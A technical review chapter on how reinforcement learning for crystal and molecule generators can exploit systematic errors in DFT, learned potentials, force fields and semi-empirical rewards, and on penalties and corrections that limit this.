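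El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, worked out how much selection such errors allow. In their model, a score is the true value plus an independent error. If both are normally distributed, a higher score still indicates a better candidate among the top scores, but less and less strongly. If the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the true values, then at high enough scores, a higher score goes with a *lower* true value. By their rule of thumb for thick tails, selecting fewer than the top 14% can be counterproductive even when the correlation between score and true value is 0.99, and selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of about 0.99995.

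### Errors that a whole chemistry shares

The calculations above treat the errors of different structures as unrelated. None of these errors changes when someone repeats the calculation. Adler, Kang and colleagues (2019) note in *Correlated Materials Design* that DFT calculations routinely converge to 0.1 meV/atom or better, while their heats of formation often differ from experiment by more than 100 meV/atom. Here, an error is random if it varies between structures without a pattern, and systematic if the errors of related structures have the same sign.

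In *MLIP Detective*, Okuno, Charoenphakdee and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent to look for failures that benchmarks miss, and found a systematic error in the universal potential MACE-MPA-0. The potential gave some surfaces with attached oxygen- or fluorine-containing molecules a higher energy than the separated pieces. These structures looked too unstable, so a search for low energies would avoid them. An error of the opposite sign would make the search favor them.

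Sampling more structures from one chemistry doesn't average out a shared error. If a potential makes every fluoride of some metal 100 meV/atom too stable, the average error over 10,000 of them is still 100 meV/atom. As with the vanadium chlorides in the previous section, this does little harm if the search covers only those fluorides, but a generator that can choose its elements will favour them.

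### Screening once and learning repeatedly

A one-off screen scores a fixed sample. In the example with the rare fault, someone who recomputes the best 100 of 10,000 candidates with a more reliable method will reject about ten and keep ninety. But when the scores are used to train a policy, they affect what it generates next, so the errors change the whole distribution of candidates.

Under the optimal policy from the previous section, $p^* \propto p_\text{base}\,e^{r/\tau}$, a false gain of 500 meV/atom multiplies a candidate's weight by 148 when $\tau$ is 0.1 eV/atom. The faulty cases therefore grow from 0.1% of the output to about 13%. When $\tau$ is 0.05 eV/atom, they make up 96%, and rechecking the top of the list no longer leaves many good candidates.

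Systematic errors can change what the policy generates without being rare or very large. If 10% of the original generator's crystals belong to a family whose energies the potential underestimates by 200 meV/atom, the optimal policy at $\tau = 0.1$ draws 45% of its crystals from that family. A policy can also learn the family's shared features and generate members that never appeared in any sample from the original generator, which a screen can't do.

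The same ability makes training useful. Prakash and colleagues selected the 2,500 best-scoring crystals from 47,795 samples of their untrained generator. Only 7.7% were metastable, unique and novel, mostly because this selection picked out known materials. For the trained policy, the figure was 45.5%.

### Energies that cannot be too low

Some quantum methods have a built-in limit on downward errors. For fixed nuclei, the ground-state energy $E_0$ is the lowest energy the electrons can have. Any trial wavefunction is a combination of exact states with energies $E_0 \le E_1 \le \dots$, and its expected energy is their weighted average:

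$$\langle E \rangle = \sum_k |c_k|^2 E_k \;\ge\; E_0, \qquad \sum_k |c_k|^2 = 1.$$

This is the variational principle. The Hartree–Fock energy is an expected energy of this kind, so searching over wavefunctions cannot lower it below $E_0$.

The bound holds only if the program evaluates the expected energy exactly. Quantum computers estimate it from a limited number of measurements. *Numerical Optimization Strategies for the Variational Hamiltonian Ansatz in Noisy Quantum Environments* (2025) reports estimates that frequently fell below $E_0$. *Reliable Optimization Under Noise in Quantum Variational Algorithms* (2025) attributes the resulting false minima to the selection effect described above.

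The methods that usually supply rewards lack this bound. A DFT program minimizes the energy given by an approximate functional, and that minimum can lie below the true ground-state energy. CCSD(T) isn't variational either. Semi-empirical methods and learned potentials use fitted parameters, and the fitting doesn't guarantee that their energies stay above the true ones.

Even the Hartree–Fock bound wouldn't stop a search from exploiting errors, because rewards are energy differences. Suppose two molecules with the same atoms have equal true energies, and Hartree–Fock puts the first 30 kJ/mol too high and the second 20 kJ/mol too high. Both energies are above the true value, as the bound requires, but the second molecule looks 10 kJ/mol more stable. Similarly, if the energy of a reference phase is too high, every candidate compared with that phase looks more stable than it really is. In the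 molecules that Pernot and colleagues studied, Hartree–Fock errors in a form of atomization energy averaged almost exactly zero, with a typical size of 3.1 kcal/mol. Some were positive and others negative, so a search could exploit them.

### Penalties for leaving the original generator

The usual protection is the KL penalty from the previous section, which keeps the policy close to the original generator, where the reward should be more reliable. As *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out, the penalty also limits how much the policy can learn. It may also fail. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that when errors make the reward heavy-tailed, a policy can get an arbitrarily high reward at almost no KL divergence while being no better than the original. "Heavy-tailed" means that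 the probability of a reward above $x$ falls more slowly than any exponential $e^{-ax}$.

The proof moves a little probability onto extreme rewards. Suppose the original generator's reward exceeds $x$ with probability $x^{-3}$ (in arbitrary units, for $x \ge 1$), and a new policy raises this probability to $1/x$. Rewards above $x$ average $1.5x$, so they contribute 1.5 to the average reward however large $x$ is. But the KL divergence is roughly $(2\ln x)/x$, which is about 0.08 for $x = 100$ and 0.002 for $x = 10{,}000$, so the penalty shrinks as the rewards become more extreme. Moving slightly more probability makes the average reward as high as desired while the divergence still shrinks towards zero as $x$ grows. With a light tail such as $e^{-x}$, the divergence would stay close to 1 at both values of $x$.

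The theorem assumes that the reward has a finite average under the original generator. It also assumes that each choice has a fixed result and that the reward depends only on the finished object, as when a model writes out a crystal one symbol at a time. It doesn't require errors to be independent of true quality. But the theorem only shows that such policies exist. Kwa and colleagues think training would more likely increase both reward and divergence, and the language reward models they tested appeared to be light-tailed. They also proved that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, weakening the penalty raises true quality without limit. That result requires quality to have no upper limit, but the stability of a crystal has one.

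The theorem's catastrophic case can't occur with a bounded reward, such as a stability score with a cut-off, but the search can still select errors. The family of crystals scored 200 meV/atom too low reached 45% of the output despite the penalty, and this didn't require a heavy tail. A KL penalty also failed to stop a drift towards fluorine compounds in one of Prakash and colleagues' runs, described in a later section.

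Most replies change how the penalty measures distance. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, use the Rényi divergence,

$$D_\alpha = \frac{1}{\alpha-1}\,\ln\, \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\text{base}}\!\left[\left(\frac{p(x)}{p_\text{base}(x)}\right)^{\alpha}\right],$$

which approaches the KL divergence as $\alpha$ approaches 1. Larger values of $\alpha$ penalize big increases in probability much more heavily. With $\alpha = 2$, the divergence in the heavy-tailed example is 4.6 for $x = 100$ and 9.2 for $x = 10{,}000$, so extreme rewards no longer come at a discount. Zhang and colleagues prove that a limit on this divergence also limits the rise in reward for tails that fall off as $e^{-x^\theta}$ with any positive $\theta$. (For $\alpha = 2$, a finite variance is enough, which covers the example.) They also trained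 a small language model on artificially heavy-tailed rewards. Under a KL penalty, its scores from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed, while under Rényi penalties they mostly levelled off.

Limiting false reward doesn't ensure real improvement. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) summarizes a method by Laidlaw and colleagues that gives a lower bound on the true improvement, provided one knows the correlation $r$ between reward and true value under the original policy. The method penalizes the chi-squared divergence, a close relative of the Rényi divergence with $\alpha = 2$, between the distributions of situations that the new and original policies encounter. The penalty's weight is proportional to $\sqrt{1-r^2}$, so a less reliable reward calls for a stronger penalty. For a crystal generator, one could estimate $r$ by running DFT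 on a sample of its output, though a small sample could easily miss a fault that affects one structure in 1,000.

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) gives a reason to doubt both kinds of penalty. In small grid-based environments, it tested whether any penalty weight would rank a policy trained on the true reward above both the original policy and one that exploited the reward. In many cases none did, because a penalty strong enough to rule out the exploiting policy also ruled out the good one. Crystal design could easily have the same problem, since the new materials people want are often ones the original generator rarely produces.

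## Systematic errors of density functionals

A penalty for moving away from the original generator helps only if the reward is reliable for the structures that generator already produces. Density functionals can be wrong about ordinary chemistry, and learned potentials reproduce their errors. Marcial, Chaudhary and colleagues (2026) tested twelve universal potentials in *Performance of universal machine learning potentials in global optimization*. Eleven were trained on PBE or PBE+U energies and one on PBEsol energies.

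### One electron shared by two protons

The hydrogen molecular ion, H₂⁺, has two protons and one electron. When the protons are very far apart, its energy is that of one hydrogen atom, −13.6 eV, because the bare proton adds nothing. The energy is the same whichever proton the electron is on, so an equal mixture of these two states also has that energy. In the mixture each proton has half an electron, so an atom with half an electron must have exactly half the energy, −6.8 eV.

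Hait and Head-Gordon (2018), in *Delocalization errors in density functional theory are essentially quadratic*, describe the general version of this argument, which uses many distant copies of a molecule with a few electrons missing. It shows that the exact energy follows a straight line between whole numbers of electrons:

$$E(N-x) = E(N) + x\,[E(N-1) - E(N)], \qquad 0 \le x \le 1.$$

Common functionals give a curve that sags below this line. Much of the sag comes from self-repulsion. A DFT program calculates the repulsion between electrons from the total density, so the result includes each electron's repulsion of itself. The exchange-correlation functional should remove this self-repulsion exactly, but approximate functionals remove too much when charge is spread out.

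For the electron in a hydrogen atom, the self-repulsion is 8.5 eV. It scales with the square of the density, so half an electron has a quarter as much. In the simplest formula for exchange, the energy scales with the density to the power 4/3, so half an electron keeps about 40% of it. The values in the table hold if this formula is exactly right for a whole atom and the electron cloud keeps its shape.

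| Contribution (eV) | Whole electron on one proton | Half an electron on each proton |
|---|---|---|
| Self-repulsion | +8.50 | +4.25 |
| Exact exchange | −8.50 | −4.25 |
| Approximate exchange | −8.50 | −6.75 |
| Error of the approximate functional | 0 | −2.50 |

In stretched H₂⁺, the approximate functional makes the spread-out electron 2.5 eV too stable, almost as much as the ion's real bond energy of about 2.8 eV. It also fails to cancel a repulsion between the two half-charged atoms, equal to 3.6 eV divided by their distance in ångströms, so at long range the computed energy falls as the protons move apart. A relaxation that starts from a well-stretched ion therefore pushes the protons further apart, although the exact forces would pull them together.

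Chemists call this delocalization error: the computed energy is too low when electrons are spread out. Hait and Head-Gordon measured it for 47 functionals and found that the energy lies below the straight line by about

$$a\,x(1-x)\,[E(N-1) - E(N)],$$

where $a$ depends on the functional and the molecule. In the H₂⁺ example, $a$ would be 0.37. Hartree–Fock has no self-repulsion and is exact for a single electron. For larger systems it usually has the opposite error, because it leaves out electron correlation, and its curve bulges above the line. When He₂⁺ is stretched, for example, PBE gives too low an energy and Hartree–Fock too high a one.

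In hybrid functionals, the share of exact exchange from Hartree–Fock makes the two errors partly cancel, but no single share works everywhere. The curvature varies even within one functional. Hait and Head-Gordon found that, for both PBE and the hybrid B3LYP, it shrinks as a carbon chain gets longer.

### Protons in the wrong place

A crystal made from an organic acid and an organic base can be a co-crystal, in which both molecules stay neutral, or a salt, in which a proton has moved from the acid to the base. Delocalization error makes the salt's separated charges too stable. In an earlier survey that relaxed 350 co-crystals with PBE, the proton wrongly moved in six. LeBlanc, Dale and colleagues studied those six with several functionals in *Pervasive Delocalisation Error Causes Spurious Proton Transfer in Organic Acid-Base Co-Crystals* (2018).

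Starting from the experimental structures, PBE-D3 and PBE0-D3, a hybrid with 25% exact exchange, moved the proton in all six crystals (D3 is a correction for dispersion forces, explained below). Three methods with more exact exchange left the proton in place: PBEh-3c, with 42%, HSE-3c, with 42% at short range, and sHF-3c, a corrected form of Hartree–Fock. The team then restarted these three from the salt structures that PBE had produced. sHF-3c moved the proton back every time, but PBEh-3c and HSE-3c often didn't, as the table shows (crystals are listed by database code).

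| Crystal | Acid | PBE-D3 and PBE0-D3 | PBEh-3c from the salt | HSE-3c from the salt | Co-crystal energy minus salt energy, HSE-3c (kcal/mol) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWUDEB | carboxylic acid | salt | salt | salt | +1.15 |
| LUNNAJ | carboxylic acid | salt | salt | salt | −1.31 |
| UJORAM | phenol | salt | salt | salt | −1.10 |
| AJAKEB | carboxylic acid | salt | co-crystal | co-crystal | no stable salt |
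| ULAWAF02 | carboxylic acid | salt | co-crystal | co-crystal | no stable salt |
| SEDJUI | phenol | salt | co-crystal | salt | −1.69 |

Bond lengths confirm that the proton moved. A neutral carboxylic acid has one short and one long carbon–oxygen bond, and the two become nearly equal in length when the acid loses its proton. In AJAKEB, the measured lengths are 1.222 and 1.307 Å, while PBE-D3 gives 1.281 and 1.291 Å. Across the six crystals, the average error in these bonds was 0.031 Å for both PBE-D3 and PBE0-D3 and about 0.01 Å for the two hybrids with 42% exact exchange. sHF-3c kept every proton in place but made the bonds too long, with an average error of 0.024 Å.

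PBE and PBE0 gave the same wrong answer in all six cases, so comparing them would not have exposed the error. A search rewarded for low PBE energy would favour such crystals, because relaxation gives them the energy of a salt whose stability PBE overestimates.

Errors of this kind can be much larger when the hydrogen moves within one molecule. Tautomers are forms of a molecule that differ in the position of a hydrogen atom and usually of some double bonds, which changes how far the electrons can spread. *Taming Tautomerism in Organic Crystal Structure Prediction* (2025) found that widely used functionals predict the wrong stable form for crystals of 2-thiobarbituric acid and of mebendazole, a drug against parasitic worms. In 19 further cases, errors in the energy difference between two crystal forms reached tens of kJ/mol, and the stability order was wrong in roughly 20–30% of the cases.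 Some functionals also greatly underestimated the barrier to moving the hydrogen, so a relaxation or simulation could cross it too easily.

Delocalization error can favour the wrong molecular shape even when every hydrogen is in the right place. Electrons spread over two linked rings more easily when the rings lie in one plane, so common functionals make flat shapes too stable. A well-studied example is ROY, a compound named after its red, orange and yellow crystals, whose flatter molecules give redder colours. Rana, Beran and Herbert (2023), in *Correcting π-delocalisation errors in conformational energies using density-corrected DFT*, found that PBE-D3 completely reversed the energy order of ROY's molecular shapes compared with coupled cluster. The errors were several kJ/mol, while about half of all pairs of crystal forms differ in energy by less than 2 kJ/mol.

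### Repairs for molecular crystals

More exact exchange helps with all of these cases, but it requires much more computation in a crystal, and 25–50% still isn't enough for reliable tautomer energies. A second repair corrects each molecule separately. One takes the molecules out of the crystal without changing their shapes, computes the energy of each with both DFT and a more accurate method, and adds the differences to the crystal's energy:

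$$E_\text{corrected} = E_\text{crystal}^\text{DFT} + \sum_i \left(E_i^\text{accurate} - E_i^\text{DFT}\right).$$

Symmetry usually leaves only a few different molecules to compute, so even coupled cluster is feasible for a drug-sized molecule. The correction can't fix errors in the forces between molecules.

Beran (2025), in *From polymorphs to cocrystals and salts*, tested both repairs on the cancer drug axitinib. Pfizer had planned to use crystal form IV, then unexpectedly found the more stable form XXV and later form XLI, which became the product. A GGA functional with a dispersion correction ranked XLI third, 3 kJ/mol above XXV. Its errors for the isolated molecule varied with the two of its five main twist angles that control how flat parts of the molecule are. Either coupled-cluster corrections or hybrid functionals made XLI the lowest in energy, and combining the two was more reliable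 than using either alone.

The same approach distinguished salts from co-crystals in three crystals of axitinib with different acids. Beran corrected the acid and axitinib as a pair rather than as single molecules, because the proton can move from one to the other. Beran also held the proton at a series of positions and compared the corrected energies along its path, because the GGA relaxation might already have moved the proton, and correcting only the final energies wouldn't fix that.

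For tautomers, *Taming Tautomerism in Organic Crystal Structure Prediction* also combined a hybrid functional with coupled-cluster corrections. Based on the refined energies, the published structure of mebendazole's form B appeared to contain the wrong tautomer, and solid-state NMR confirmed this. Experimental structures can therefore be faulty references too, at least for hydrogen positions, which X-ray diffraction determines poorly.

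Density-corrected DFT is a less demanding option. A standard DFT calculation finds the density by minimizing the approximate energy, so a faulty functional also produces a faulty density. Density-corrected DFT instead evaluates the functional on a Hartree–Fock density, which has no self-repulsion. When Rana and colleagues used this method for the single-molecule corrections, the relative energies of the crystal forms came within 1 kJ/mol of the benchmark. The method helps only when most of the error comes from the density, and a proposed test for this proved unreliable for large molecules. It also makes forces harder to compute. LeBlanc and colleagues considered it unsuitable for their co-crystals because the error there changes the geometry.

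*Density-Corrected Density Functional Theory for Solids* (Kim, Song and colleagues, 2026) extends density correction to solids such as silicon, but the method requires a Hartree–Fock calculation on the whole crystal, which takes far more computation than PBE. None of these corrections is fast enough to score every candidate during training. For now they are used to check a short list of candidates, so the policy still learns from uncorrected energies.

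### A loose packing and a layered crystal

PBE makes an error on sodium cyanamide, Na₂CN₂, that a learned potential can copy. Marcial and colleagues used universal potentials to search for the compound's most stable structure, then recomputed the candidates with DFT. The search found a structure whose PBE energy is 1.9 meV/atom below that of the known one. The new structure is much more loosely packed, with 17.8 Å³ per atom instead of 13.4. With all the other functionals they tried, its energy is 16 to 56 meV/atom above that of the known structure.

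Most of the potentials trained on PBE data also put the loose structure lowest. Recomputing with PBE would only have confirmed this result. The study doesn't identify the cause, but PBE tends to make solids too loose. Kothakonda, Kaplan and colleagues (2023) tested about 1,000 compounds in *Testing the r2SCAN Density Functional for the Thermodynamic Stability of Solids* and found that PBE overestimates the volume by 0.77 Å³ per atom on average, compared with 0.24 Å³ for r2SCAN.

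This error matters more for choosing a structure than for training a generator. PBE makes the loose packing too stable, by 18 to 58 meV/atom relative to the other functionals. With the KL penalty described earlier and $\tau = 0.1$ eV/atom, this error multiplies the structure's weight by only 1.2 to 1.8, but a search that reports only the lowest-energy structure gets the wrong answer.

Missing dispersion forces cause a different kind of false minimum. Dispersion is a weak attraction between atoms whose electron clouds fluctuate together, and at long range its energy falls off as $1/R^6$. PBE computes the exchange-correlation energy at each point from the density and its gradient there, so it predicts too weak an attraction between two layers whose electron clouds hardly overlap.

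The layered compound CYI contains sheets of yttrium and iodine with pairs of carbon atoms between them. PBE and r2SCAN both favour a structure in which the carbon pairs are tilted, while PBEsol and functionals with dispersion corrections give the structure found in experiments. Functionals without dispersion corrections got the distance between layers wrong by 0.2–0.5 Å, and the learned potentials overestimated it by 1–2 Å. PBEsol also lacks a dispersion term, but it generally binds solids more tightly than PBE, which may be why it gets the right structure.

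Dispersion corrections such as D3 add almost no computing time, but they can double-count attraction that the functional already includes. SCAN, from which r2SCAN was derived, already includes much of this attraction at medium range. When Kothakonda and colleagues added a dispersion term to SCAN, the average error in the formation energies of weakly bound solids rose from 105 to 132 meV/atom. Adding one to r2SCAN did less harm. The error over all solids rose from 92 to 99 meV/atom, while predicted volumes improved slightly.

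The results for CYI also show that comparing functionals is useful only if they differ in the ingredient that could be causing the error. PBE and r2SCAN agree on the wrong structure because both lack long-range dispersion, just as PBE and PBE0 agreed on the wrong proton positions because neither has enough exact exchange. In the same study, all the functionals tested, including those with dispersion, predicted that a newly found structure of MgB₃C₃ is more stable than the layered ones proposed earlier, which is better evidence but not proof.

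Disagreement between functionals can also be hard to interpret. The energy difference between two forms of lithium boride is −3.5 meV/atom with PBE, +26.6 with r2SCAN and −25.6 with PBEsol. These results show that the answer is uncertain by tens of meV/atom, but they don't show which functional is most accurate.

### Corrections for oxygen and transition metals

Errors are usually larger when comparing a compound with its elements than when comparing two structures of one compound, because the bonding changes more. PBE underestimates the stability of most compounds relative to their elements. In oxides, part of the error comes from the oxygen molecule, which PBE binds too strongly. Databases therefore add corrections fitted to experiments. The Materials Project lowers the energy of an oxide by about 0.69 eV per oxygen atom.

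For barium titanate, BaTiO₃, the correction comes to 0.41 eV/atom, about four times the usual 0.1 eV/atom limit for calling a crystal metastable. If the competing phases are BaO and TiO₂, both sides have three oxygen atoms and the correction cancels. It doesn't cancel when a competing phase is oxygen gas, or a peroxide, whose oxygen atoms are bonded in pairs and have a smaller correction. In those comparisons, an error in the correction becomes an error in the energy above hull.

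Many transition-metal compounds need another correction because delocalization error spreads their d electrons too widely. The PBE+U method adds an energy proportional to $U\,n(1-n)$ for each d orbital, where $n$ is the orbital's occupation and $U$ is a strength set by the user. The term is zero for an empty or full orbital and largest for a half-filled one, so it counteracts the sag of the energy curve described above. The correction adds little computing time, but the best $U$ differs between materials.

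The Materials Project applies $U$ to eight metals (vanadium, chromium, manganese, iron, cobalt, nickel, molybdenum and tungsten), and only in oxides and fluorides. Iron oxide is therefore calculated with $U$ and metallic iron without it, and a further fitted correction for each metal atom puts their energies on a common scale. Aduru (2026), in *Chemistry-resolved disagreement between Materials Project-compatible PBE(+U) and r2SCAN stability verdicts*, cites an argument by Warford, Thiemann and Csányi that this selective use of $U$ puts two incompatible energy surfaces into one dataset. A generator moves between these surfaces whenever it replaces the sulfur in an iron compound with oxygen.

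*A Simple Linear Relation Solves Unphysical DFT Energy Corrections* (2024) argues that adding any fixed amount gives unphysical results and false positives in searches for new materials. It proposes a proportional correction called "110% PBE", which in effect multiplies each formation energy by about 1.1. Suppose half the atoms in an oxide are oxygen and PBE gives it a formation energy of +0.10 eV/atom. The additive correction lowers this to −0.24 eV/atom, so an unstable compound looks stable against its elements. The proportional correction gives +0.11 eV/atom and can never change the sign.

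Whether −0.24 is a false positive depends on the source of the error. If PBE's error comes mainly from the oxygen molecule, every oxide needs the same shift per oxygen atom, however weakly the oxide is bound, and the additive correction is right. The proportional correction multiplies every formation energy by 1.1, which also multiplies every distance from the hull by 1.1 and leaves the same phases on the hull. As a reward, it avoids the false positives that additive corrections create but keeps any that PBE itself creates.

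### From PBE to r2SCAN

Using a better functional for all the energies is a more direct solution. *Aligning Heterogeneous DFT Datasets* (2026) found that the average error in formation energies relative to experiment was 164 meV/atom for PBE and 87 meV/atom for r2SCAN. Kothakonda and colleagues report that r2SCAN calculations take 2.7 times as long as PBE calculations. Their results show that the improvement depends strongly on the type of compound.

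| Average error in formation energy (meV/atom) | PBE | SCAN | r2SCAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compounds containing transition metals | 137 | 114 | 97 |
| Weakly bound solids | 86 | 105 | 84 |
| Intermetallics made only of transition metals | 70 | 148 | 86 |

PBE is therefore more accurate for transition-metal alloys. The newer functionals also have a smaller advantage in the comparison that most crystal rewards use. Aduru cites work by Bartel and colleagues on 646 reactions in which a compound separates into products that include other compounds. The average errors were 70 meV/atom for PBE and 59 meV/atom for SCAN.

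Errors for individual materials can still be large despite these averages. *Predicting Novel Stable Materials for Experimental Synthesis* (2026) rechecked 166 candidate materials with SCAN, and only 109 remained within 1 meV/atom of the hull. PBE had put NiCl₃ on the hull, but SCAN put it 109 meV/atom above, and experiments have found only NiCl₂. PBE also put the known structure of barium iodide 9 meV/atom above a hypothetical one.

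Aduru made a much larger comparison using GNoME, a database of crystals that Google DeepMind generated and selected with PBE-level stability calculations. The release includes r2SCAN results for 139,541 of the crystals, and these place about 13% of them above the Materials Project hull. The share is 4.0% for four-metal alloys without lanthanides or elements from scandium to zinc, and 30.7% for four-element oxides that contain an element from scandium to zinc but no lanthanide. Crystals containing any of the eight metals that can receive a $U$ correction were much more likely to change from stable to unstable.

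These figures measure disagreement and don't show which method is right. Besides changing the functional, the recalculation relaxed the structures again and may have found different magnetic states. Composition is still useful for deciding what to recompute. When 20% of the crystals could be recomputed, choosing them by distance from the hull alone found 40.4% of the changes, while also using composition found 45.8%.

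### Calibrating an ensemble on experiments

An ensemble of functionals turns such disagreements into an error estimate. The idea is older than universal potentials, but running several DFT calculations for every structure takes a lot of computation. Kellner, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Errors that matter*, replaced each functional with a learned potential. They trained five, on PBE, PBEsol, PBE+U, r2SCAN and r2SCAN-D3 energies, and combined them as

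$$E = \sum_i w_i E_i, \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1.$$

They fitted a probability distribution over the weights instead of choosing one set. The centre of the distribution gives the best prediction, and its spread gives the uncertainty. They chose the distribution so that experimental values would fall within the predicted uncertainty about as often as they should. They used the energies needed to separate 222 molecules into atoms, and similar energies, lattice constants and stiffness values for 44 simple solids. The ensemble therefore estimates error relative to experiment, unlike a committee trained on one functional.

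A direct version needs five simulations, each evaluating all five potentials, so it takes 25 times the computation of a single potential. The team reduced this to about the computation of one potential by letting the five share most of their network, and by running one simulation and estimating the results of the other four from it. They tested the method on the density and structure of 21 liquids. Its predictions were about as accurate as the best available DFT reference, and the spread was a useful guide to their reliability.

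The main weakness is that the estimated uncertainty is zero when all five potentials give the same wrong energy difference. The weights add up to one, so every combination gives that difference too. None of the five functionals contains exact exchange, so the ensemble could easily miss the misplaced protons in acid–base crystals. Kellner and colleagues also removed outliers before fitting, including solid noble gases, which didn't form because the potentials include only interactions between nearby atoms. That makes the fit more robust but leaves out some of the failures a search might find. Simple solids and liquids are also a limited test for the unusual crystals a generator proposes.

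### Learned functionals

A neural network can also replace the exchange-correlation formula. The program still performs a DFT calculation, so this is much slower than a learned potential, but it could correct the error at its source. The best-known current example is Microsoft's Skala. Hybrids use exact exchange to account for distant parts of the electron cloud. As *Beyond the Ground State* (2026) explains, Skala instead learns to combine information about the electrons at different points in space.

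Skala 1.1 has a weighted average error of 2.8 kcal/mol on a standard set of 55 molecular benchmarks, according to Microsoft Research's *Broadening access to Skala creates a faster path to predictive DFT* (2026). In *Machine-learned exchange-correlation functionals for molecules, solids, and reactive surfaces* (2026), Abdallah, Jin and colleagues give 3.23 kcal/mol for one of the best hybrid functionals. Skala takes about as long as r2SCAN on graphics processors. Skala's training data contain atoms and molecules but no crystals, so its accuracy for solids needs separate testing.

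*Native implementation of the machine-learned Skala exchange-correlation functional in CP2K* (Pototschnig, Pöschel and colleagues, 2026) reports those tests. For crystals of carbon dioxide, ammonia and urea, the energy holding the molecules together differed from a high-accuracy reference by 1.5 kJ/mol on average. For the relative energies of 13 forms of ice, the average error was 0.8 kJ/mol. This accuracy is enough to distinguish many crystal forms, but it requires a large basis set. With a smaller one, the error for the carbon dioxide, ammonia and urea crystals was 8 kJ/mol.

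Skala did worse on the equilibrium lattice constants of ten simple solids, underestimating all of them. For lithium chloride the error was about 3%, which makes the volume about 9% too small. The team suspects that the cause is the lack of crystals in the training data, although basis sets and the dispersion correction may contribute. If this bias extends to other solids, a search based on Skala could favour structures that are too dense, the opposite of PBE's error with sodium cyanamide.

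Abdallah and colleagues included solids and surfaces in the training data for their functional, CIDER26SS. They tested it on carbon monoxide on platinum, where experiments show the molecule sits directly above a metal atom but standard functionals place it in the hollows between atoms. CIDER26SS gave the right position even when trained without any data on solid platinum or its surfaces. But it is less accurate than Skala for molecules, with an error of 4.1 kcal/mol on the benchmark where Skala's is 2.8.

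Learned functionals are still rarely used. Abdallah and colleagues explain that many earlier ones were accurate only for a narrow range of chemistry, and that DM21, a prominent one, was slow and numerically unstable. Access is improving. Skala now runs in CP2K, a widely used program for solids, and Microsoft is working with the developers of VASP, which produced much of the training data for today's universal potentials. Using a learned functional for rewards would still require recomputing a large training set and every reference phase on the hull. Accurate data for solids are also scarce, so a new functional's errors may be harder to recognize than those of PBE, which chemists have studied for decades.

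## Force fields and semi-empirical methods as rewards for molecular geometry

When DFT is too slow to supply the reward, designers often use a force field or a semi-empirical method instead. A force field can compute an energy only after someone has listed which atoms are bonded to which, and better parameters can't remove this limitation.

### What a list of bonds leaves out

A typical molecular force field adds up five kinds of term:

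$$E = \sum_\text{bonds} k_b(r-r_0)^2 + \sum_\text{angles} k_\theta(\theta-\theta_0)^2 + \sum_\text{torsions} \frac{V_n}{2}\left[1+\cos(n\phi-\gamma)\right] + \sum_{i<j}\left(\frac{q_iq_j}{4\pi\varepsilon_0 r_{ij}} + 4\epsilon_{ij}\left[\frac{\sigma_{ij}^{12}}{r_{ij}^{12}} - \frac{\sigma_{ij}^{6}}{r_{ij}^{6}}\right]\right)$$

The bond and angle terms model bonds and angles as springs with an ideal length $r_0$ or ideal angle $\theta_0$. The torsion term is the energy of twisting the molecule around a bond by an angle $\phi$. The last sum runs over pairs of atoms at least three bonds apart. It includes the interaction between fixed charges $q$ and a van der Waals term, which is strongly repulsive when atoms overlap and weakly attractive a little further out.

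A bond modeled as a spring never breaks. For a carbon–carbon single bond, a common value of $k_b$ is 310 kcal/mol per Å², so stretching the bond by 1 Å raises the energy by 310 kcal/mol, and stretching it further raises the energy more. Pulling ethane apart into two halves actually takes only about 90 kcal/mol. Atoms that aren't on the list of bonded pairs can't form a bond either, because the van der Waals term pushes them apart before they get close enough.

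The formula also leaves out bond strength, since every spring has zero energy at its own ideal length. A force field can rank two shapes of ethanol, but it can't calculate that ethanol is about 51 kJ/mol more stable than dimethyl ether, which consists of the same atoms. Nor can it predict whether a newly proposed molecule would be stable, so a generator free to choose its own bonds could propose an explosive chain of oxygen atoms and still score well, provided the force field had parameters for it.

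### Fitted errors in PM6 and GFN2-xTB

PM6 and GFN2-xTB do not need a list of bonds. CP2K's short tutorial *eXtended Tight Binding* divides the energy of GFN1-xTB, the predecessor of GFN2-xTB, into four parts: electronic energy, repulsion between pairs of atoms, dispersion, and a correction for attractions involving halogens. Bonds form and break as the electrons rearrange. This is why Simm and colleagues could use PM6 to reward a policy for placing single atoms.

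The errors of semi-empirical methods depend partly on how their parameters were fitted. PM6's heats of formation are wrong by about 4.4 kcal/mol on average for compounds of the common organic elements, over four times the limit for chemical accuracy, and the original version makes dispersion and hydrogen bonds too weak. GFN2-xTB was fitted mainly to molecular geometries, vibrational frequencies and noncovalent interactions, so it is more reliable for those than for reaction energies.

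Errors also depend on the elements involved. *Extensions to Extended Tight-Binding Methods for Transition-Metal Containing Systems* describes the xTB methods as less accurate for transition metals than for ordinary organic molecules. *Optimizing Extended Tight-Binding Methods for Metal-Surface Interactions* (2025) reports that the standard parameters can give qualitatively wrong answers on metal surfaces, and that refitting them cut the errors there by roughly 20–60% but made the method less reliable elsewhere. A newer method, *g-xTB* (2025), covers the elements up to lawrencium and is designed to match the accuracy of a good hybrid functional at about the speed of the older xTB methods.

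These weaknesses matter most for a generator that can choose its elements. A generator that only arranges ordinary organic molecules has fewer weaknesses to exploit, and GFN2-xTB produced no unphysical minima in a test described in the next section.

### A reward for small forces

Zhou, An and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning for Stable Molecule Generation*, rewarded small forces instead of low energy. Their method, RLPF, fine-tunes a generator that starts from random noise and turns it into a molecule in 1,000 small steps, settling the elements and positions together. The finished molecule of $N$ atoms earns

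$$r = -\sqrt{\frac{1}{3N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}|\mathbf{F}_i|^2}.$$

Unlike an energy reward, a force reward needs no reference energies, because forces don't depend on the energy of the separate atoms. It also can't rise above zero, so a family of molecules whose energies are all 1 eV too low gets no extra reward from that error.

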